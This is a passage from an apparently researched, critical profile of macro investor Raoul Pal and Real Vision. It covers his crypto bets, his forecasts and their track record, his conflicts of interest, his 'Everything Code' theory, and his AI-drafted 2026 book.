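Real Vision discussed Terra's crash openly. Pal recorded a video about it on 13 May, while it was still unfolding, according to Real Vision (2022). At the end of the month, the company gave its paying crypto members a session on what had gone wrong, Real Vision's *Flash Update* (2022), with Jose Maria Macedo of the research and investment group Delphi Digital. Macedo knew the project well, but his firm had invested in Terra's reserve fund that February and lost $10 million, as CoinGape's *Big Investors in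 Terra LUNA Finally Break Silence* reported.

### Hedgeye's attack

Hedgeye sells investment research and runs its own financial media, so it competes with both of Pal's businesses, though it had also been a partner. Its chief executive, Keith McCullough, once appeared on Real Vision, which then offered "friends of Hedgeye" a week's access for $1. McCullough also interviewed Pal for Hedgeye's *Real Conversations* (2021) in November, near the peak of the crypto market.

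Six months later, Hedgeye accused Real Vision of leading its viewers into ruin. It cited Pal's forecast that Bitcoin would reach at least $250,000 by March 2022, which was far too high, and advertised its own signals as having got customers out in time.

The Hedgeye article's most serious charge, that Pal told investors to put their entire net worth into crypto, goes further than the evidence it prints. Pal was describing his own portfolio. Hedgeye also misreports what he said, claiming that he had gone from 20% in crypto to 100%. In a longer quotation later in the article, he says that the portfolio was already all crypto and that about 20% of it had gone into coins he knew little about. More damagingly, Pal told Hedgeye's audience that for a 30-year-old, "your only chance is crypto". A worried young viewer could easily have taken that as an instruction to invest everything, though it wasn't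 one.

### Real Vision in 2025 and 2026

Pal still runs the company. EconoTimes' *Raoul Pal Says AI Demand Persisted Through a Temporary Liquidity Setback* described him as its founder and chief executive in November 2026. Real Vision now calls itself a "financial knowledge and education platform" and has a free tier. NexusFi's *Real Vision*, an entry in a trading directory, lists a paid membership at $399 a year, nearly the same as the full price in 2014.

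The most recent figures on Real Vision's size come from *Strategic Brand Alignment*, an undated pitch to sponsors, probably from 2025 or 2026. It carries the company's name but is not hosted on its website, so its origin is uncertain. It lists more than 150,000 members, of whom more than 15,000 pay. If Pal's earlier figure of 45,000 counted the same kind of subscriber, Real Vision has lost about two thirds of them. Some of those who remain pay more, since the pitch values a higher-tier subscriber at $2,950 over an average stay of 3.6 years, or about $820 a year.

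The pitch also puts the total raised from investors at $50 million. Real Vision had reported raising more than $25 million by November 2020, and CoinDesk's $35 million would have brought the total to at least $60 million. The $25 million and $35 million may overlap, or Real Vision may not have received the last $10 million.

If the pitch is genuine, sponsorship has become a central part of the business. A company can buy the title sponsorship of a show, create a course with Real Vision's editors, or pay for a campaign around the first sale of a new crypto token. Real Vision says it vets its partners and turns down low-quality projects whatever their budget. But it offers sponsors a place inside its programmes, where viewers will find it harder to tell promotion from journalism. It tells sponsors, "We don't sell ads. We integrate brands into trust." It lists among its successes a course made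 with Ledn, a company that lends against Bitcoin, and says Ledn named Real Vision as its top source of referrals.

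## How did Pal move from macro research to crypto and the "exponential age"?

Pal became interested in Bitcoin while he was expecting the financial system to break. Bitcoin is a digital currency run by a worldwide network of computers rather than by a bank or government, and its software limits the supply to 21 million coins. In a 2021 Real Vision post, *Crypto had a major VAR-shock test and NOTHING happened reports Raoul Pal*, he dates his interest to 2012, the year of "The End Game", and says he saw a financial system "that doesn't break in times of stress". Only GMI's private back issues would show when he first wrote about Bitcoin. He told McCormack that it had been part of Real Vision since the first video, which would mean 2014.

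### Buying, selling and buying again

Pal says he first bought bitcoin at about $200. Bitcoin passed that price in 2013 and stayed close to it for much of 2015, so he could have bought in either year. He sold at $2,000 or $3,000, when "all the forking happened". In a fork, some of the network's users adopt different rules and create a rival coin, such as Bitcoin Cash in August 2017. Pal worried that these rival coins would make bitcoin less valuable.

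He had made at least ten times his money, but he missed bitcoin's rise to almost $20,000 that December. The price then fell by more than 80%, and by the time he spoke to McCormack in 2019 he had "recently got back in". Bitcoin cost more than $3,000 even at the bottom of that slump, so he must have paid more than he had sold for.

By then he had a fuller argument for owning Bitcoin. Governments, banks and companies had borrowed too much, he said, and with interest rates near or below zero, central banks had little left to fight a recession with. Shares were expensive and some bonds were certain to lose money. Bitcoin gave people the option to leave that system, though he accepted that it was too volatile to be money yet.

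He illustrated the bet with the example of someone who has £10,000 and puts £1,000 into bitcoin. If the coins become worthless, £9,000 is left. If they rise a hundredfold, the total is £109,000. On those figures, the bet breaks even on average if the chance of the hundredfold rise is 1%.

Nobody knew how likely bitcoin was to rise a hundredfold from its price in the summer of 2019, to about $1 million a coin. Pal took confidence from stock-to-flow, a price model by an anonymous analyst called PlanB, and said it "works perfectly". The model compares the number of existing coins with the number created each year. It includes no measure of demand, though Pal described it as comparing demand with supply. He also warned that bitcoin could fall 90%, so his advice to keep the stake small was sensible, but he soon stopped following it himself.

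### India and the algorithms

Pal was already treating technology as a force in macro investing in 2017, when he discussed India with CMC Markets. The government had cancelled large banknotes at the end of 2016, and at first he shared the general outrage. Then he read about Aadhaar, a biometric identity system that by his figures covered 1.2 billion of India's 1.3 billion people. Someone without a birth certificate could open a bank account with a fingerprint in 20 seconds. The state could pay subsidies directly to the poor, and the new deposits would give banks money to lend for roads and bridges.

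Much of this enthusiasm was justified. UPI, the payment system Pal praised, was handling about 20 billion transactions a month by late 2025. But he was wrong to compare it to Bitcoin as a system without a middleman, because UPI moves money between ordinary bank accounts. India's success suggests that a country can have fast, cheap digital payments without crypto.

In the same interview he predicted that algorithms would "take over a lot of what global macro does", because they could spot imbalances in the business cycle. He expected AI to take much longer to learn how to construct trades and trace their knock-on effects. He thought humans would have "less space than people think", and probably only for genius. Two years later he told McCormack that a 15-year-old should choose a career very carefully because of AI. He thought creativity was the human element that machines could not replicate.

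### The insolvency wave that did not come

Pal moved heavily into bitcoin after the pandemic began. Real Vision's *The Unfolding*, a presentation from 8 April 2020, set out three phases. Investors would first panic and sell whatever they could for cash. A hopeful rebound would follow, and then companies and households whose income had not recovered would default on their debts.

The Daily Hodl's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Executive Shifts Portfolio to Bitcoin (BTC)* reported on 6 April 2020 that Pal expected shares to fall 20% soon, then rebound for three or four months before "the largest insolvency event in all history". According to The Informer Post, he saw a 70% chance of a full debt deflation, in which falling prices and incomes make debts harder to repay.

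Asia Times (2020) reported that Pal was moving 25% of his portfolio into bitcoin. Later that month, he made the April issue of Global Macro Investor free, according to CryptoGlobe (2020). In it, he called gold "the protection of our assets" and bitcoin "the call option on the future system."

Shares had been rising since late March. Pal compared this with the rally of about six months that followed the 1929 crash, according to Copper's *Why this macro investor’s Bitcoin pivot sows seeds of discontent* (2020). After that rally, US shares lost most of their value.

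On 29 June he explained to McCormack (2020), in *WTF is Going on in the Markets?*, why shares might soon fall again. He said pension funds use forecasts of company profits to decide how many shares to hold. The crash had cut shares from 65% of their portfolios to 45%, and they had bought enough to get back to 57%. Profit forecasts had since dropped, so the funds would have to sell down to 45% again. He also said that if the biggest economic event of a lifetime did not trigger the debt crisis, "then we're all wrong".

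The crisis Pal predicted did not come. The S&P 500 rose from about 3,050 that day to 3,756 at the end of the year, and it never returned to its March low. Some large retailers and oil companies failed, but US business bankruptcies fell slightly in 2020 and by about a third in 2021. Governments replaced much of the lost income, and central banks kept credit flowing. Pal knew about the stimulus but thought "the drugs don't work". He had underrated central banks in the same way during the euro crisis.

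He was far more successful with bitcoin, which cost about $7,000 in early April 2020. By October he had more than half of his capital in it, according to *Bitcoin might be worth $1,000,000 in 2025* (Adesina, 2020). The following March the price was close to $50,000, about seven times its April level (Fortune, 2021). However, Pal had bought bitcoin partly as protection against a financial collapse, and it soared during a recovery in which shares also rose, so his profit is not evidence for his forecast of a collapse.

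### Prices with deadlines

On 7 October 2020, with bitcoin at about $10,600, Pal said it would reach $1 million in five years. He expected an "enormous wall of money" from institutions to push up the price (Business Insider, 2020). Large institutions did invest, but five years later the price was only a little over $120,000, almost 90% below his forecast. Anyone who had bought that day and held on had still made about eleven times their money.

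Pal's shorter-term forecasts were less accurate. In 2021, a subscriber commenting at Real Vision said Pal's targets for that year were about $400,000 for bitcoin and $20,000 for ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Bitcoin was then at $55,000 and ether at $2,750. They peaked in November at about $69,000 and $4,900, and each lost more than three quarters of its value over the next year.

Pal reached the $400,000 figure by extending bitcoin's past trend on a logarithmic chart, as The Informer Post explained. A straight line on such a chart means the same percentage growth every year. That is easier to achieve when an asset is tiny than when it is already worth a trillion dollars.

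He used a similar projection in October 2025, when he told Institutional Investor that the crypto market would grow from $4 trillion to about $100 trillion by 2032. That requires growth of nearly 60% a year for seven years. By May 2026 the market had shrunk to about $2.7 trillion, according to TradeBytes (2026).

### The exponential age

Pal's earliest dated use of "exponential age" seems to be in *The Exponential Age* (2021), a Real Vision video filmed on 10 April. He argued that crypto was a "black hole" sucking in the world's talent and value. He also thought central banks had calmed currencies and interest rates so much that traditional macro trades no longer offered large gains. Later that month, Real Vision told members that his framework had "shifted recently". One subscriber asked what had happened to the 1929 pattern and the insolvency phase.

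Pal does not appear to credit anyone else with the phrase "exponential age", but he probably didn't invent it. Other technology forecasters were already using it, and the technology writer Azeem Azhar had run a newsletter called *Exponential View* since 2015. Azhar published *Exponential*, a book about the transition to an "exponential age", in autumn 2021, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Azeem Azhar* (2022). Pal had used the phrase several months earlier.

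Pal reasons that governments owe too much to repay, so they borrow again whenever a loan falls due. The United States had $9.7 trillion to refinance in 2026, according to Crypto News Live's *Raoul Pal Says AI Is No Longer a Tech Story* (2026). He believes central banks must create money to keep this debt affordable, which debases the currency. Savers then buy things that are hard to create more of, such as houses, shares and bitcoin, and their prices rise.

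In Real Vision's *Welcome to "The Exponential Age"* (2021), Pal argues that most of those gains are an illusion because the money used to measure them has lost value. If the currency supply grows 8% a year, a house whose price rises 8% has gained nothing by his measure, and a crypto token that rises 40% has gained about 30%. He expects technology and crypto to perform this well because each new user makes a network more valuable to the others, so growing adoption raises prices on top of debasement.

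### The Everything Code

In 2023 Pal combined this argument with his older work on the business cycle and called the result the Everything Code. Real Vision's *Best of 2023*, an interview recorded that April, presents it as the culmination of 30 years of research. Pal had once said that he did not try to explain what drives the cycle, but he now argued that refinancing needs determine how much money central banks and governments supply, and that this liquidity drives the economy, the ISM index and crypto prices.

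The ISM index has not fitted this account well. It spent most of 2023, 2024 and 2025 below 50, yet bitcoin rose from under $17,000 to more than $120,000. The index also fell to 46 in June 2023. Pal had once put the chance of recession at 100% at that level, but no recession followed.

The theory also includes an equation in which economic growth is the sum of growth in population, productivity and debt. Pal uses it to argue that ageing countries have borrowed to make up for missing workers, and that AI and robots could replace the debt. But total output is the number of people multiplied by output per person. Borrowing can affect growth only through those two, so adding debt as a third term risks counting the same growth twice.

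A Real Vision subscriber raised a different objection in 2021, arguing that if shares were rising because the dollar was losing value, everything else priced in dollars should be rising too. The subscriber asked why milk, eggs, wages and company revenues weren't going up 15% a year, and thought a simpler explanation was that people who had grown rich from technology were bidding up a limited supply of fashionable investments.

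According to Video Highlight's summary of his talk *Unraveling The Exponential Age*, Pal says the money central banks create by buying bonds goes into assets rather than goods. As evidence, he cites a 97.5% correlation between the S&P 500 and a measure of money in five large economies.

This is a reasonable answer to the question about eggs, but it weakens the claim that currency debasement is the cause. If a dollar buys fewer shares but about as many groceries, then shares have become more expensive, and the currency may be nearly as useful as before. The correlation isn't strong evidence either, because any two things that rise steadily for years will be correlated. Pal originally divided share prices by the Federal Reserve's balance sheet alone. Between April 2022 and autumn 2025, that balance sheet shrank by about a quarter, while the S&P 500 rose by more than half.

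### What Pal sells and owns

Pal co-founded Exponential Age Asset Management in 2021, the year he adopted the phrase. Its main fund invests in 12 to 14 crypto hedge funds for rich families and institutions. The Grid, a directory of crypto companies, says the firm decides what the fund holds using a macro model by Pal and Julien Bittel, GMI's head of macro research. In the Institutional Investor interview, Pal said that the usual 2% allocation to crypto was far too low and that about 5% would be better, an increase that would benefit his firm.

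He also co-founded *The Exponentialist*, a research service that costs $1,500 a year. On its sales page, Pal warns that an "Economic Singularity" will arrive by 2030 and that "we have 4 years to make as much money as possible". According to the page, its portfolio had outperformed the Nasdaq by nearly two times since early 2023, with 92% of its holdings in profit. Early 2023 was a flattering starting point, because technology shares had fallen sharply in 2022.

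Pal's own money is mostly in crypto, though his accounts of what he owned don't always match. He said in 2024 that he had gone "all in" on Ethereum in about September 2020, but according to press reports from October 2020, more than half his capital was in bitcoin. In March 2024, The Daily Hodl's *Former Goldman Sachs Executive Reveals Current ‘Max Risk’ Crypto Allocation* (2024) listed his main holdings as crypto hedge funds, digital art, and the tokens of two newer networks, Solana and Sui. A month later he said he was "80% SOL" (Solana's token), with some of the rest in his own firm's fund.

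Solana was an excellent choice if Pal bought near the low, but he does not give his purchase prices. The Daily Hodl (2024) calculated that Solana had risen by more than 1,240% since the end of 2022, compared with about 155% for ether.

Pal's clearest conflict of interest involves Sui. He sits on the board of the Sui Foundation, which promotes the network. The foundation's announcement of a new managing director quotes him saying that Sui will be "the entry point for the next billion crypto users". He has disclosed the board seat and that he owned the token, but someone who hears only the forecast would not know that he has reasons beyond his research to make it.

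### AI agents and the 2026 book

By 2026 Pal was describing AI and crypto as parts of one system. He expects AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to pay for things over crypto networks. This is plausible because software can hold a crypto account without a bank. But a company can let its agents use its ordinary bank account or card. Even if agents use crypto, they could pay in stablecoins and spend very little on the networks' own tokens, which are what Pal owns.

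In May he proposed a "Universal Code", according to Crypto News Live. He argued that all complex systems tend towards producing as much intelligence as possible from each unit of energy, and that the financial system was reorganising around spending on AI.

Six months later, in EconoTimes on 2 November, he blamed a fall in the market on an oil shock, which he said had slowed global liquidity, strengthened the dollar and raised short-term interest rates. He called the setback temporary and cited rising use of AI by machines, growing revenue at the AI company Anthropic, and $2.49 trillion in signed cloud contracts as evidence that demand for AI had survived.

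Some of this evidence may overlap. The same site reported that day that Anthropic had $895.4 billion in commitments. If most of that is for cloud computing, Anthropic alone could account for about a third of the contracts Pal cited, and its ability to pay would depend on the revenue growth he listed separately.

Pal's warnings about AI mainly concern work and wealth. He predicted on the podcast Pro to Pro that superintelligence would arrive within five years and that politics would split between humanists and transhumanists, who want to merge people with technology. The Exponentialist's sales page, which includes performance figures to March 2026, says that "normal" businesses cannot survive the change. It also suggests that whoever trains a sufficiently capable AI on global markets could capture all the value in them, in which case The Exponentialist's monthly list of shares and tokens would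 offer little protection.

Pal's first book, *The Everything Code*, came out on 3 November 2026. On its page for the book (2026), the publisher, Harriman House, describes technology and crypto as "life rafts in a broken financial system". It also promises that the book "ensures you can secure your financial future", although no investment book can ensure that.

An AI tool called Weave drafted the book from Pal's speeches, frameworks and published work. Pal said he would never have had time to write it himself because he was "juggling four roles". Editors then shaped and checked the text, according to Pan Macmillan's *Macro analyst Raoul Pal and Harriman House announce "human originated, AI-facilitated" book*. The cover carries the label "human originated, AI-facilitated", and an author's note explains the process.

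The publisher is open about using AI but less clear about how the tool works. The announcement describes Weave as "grounded" in Pal's archive, while one executive says it was "trained on nothing but Raoul's own writing". Grounding means giving an existing AI model particular documents to work from. Such a model has normally learned to write from a vast number of other people's texts, and one man's archive is almost certainly too small to replace them. The company can reasonably say that the ideas came from Pal's work, but probably not that the tool learned only from his writing.
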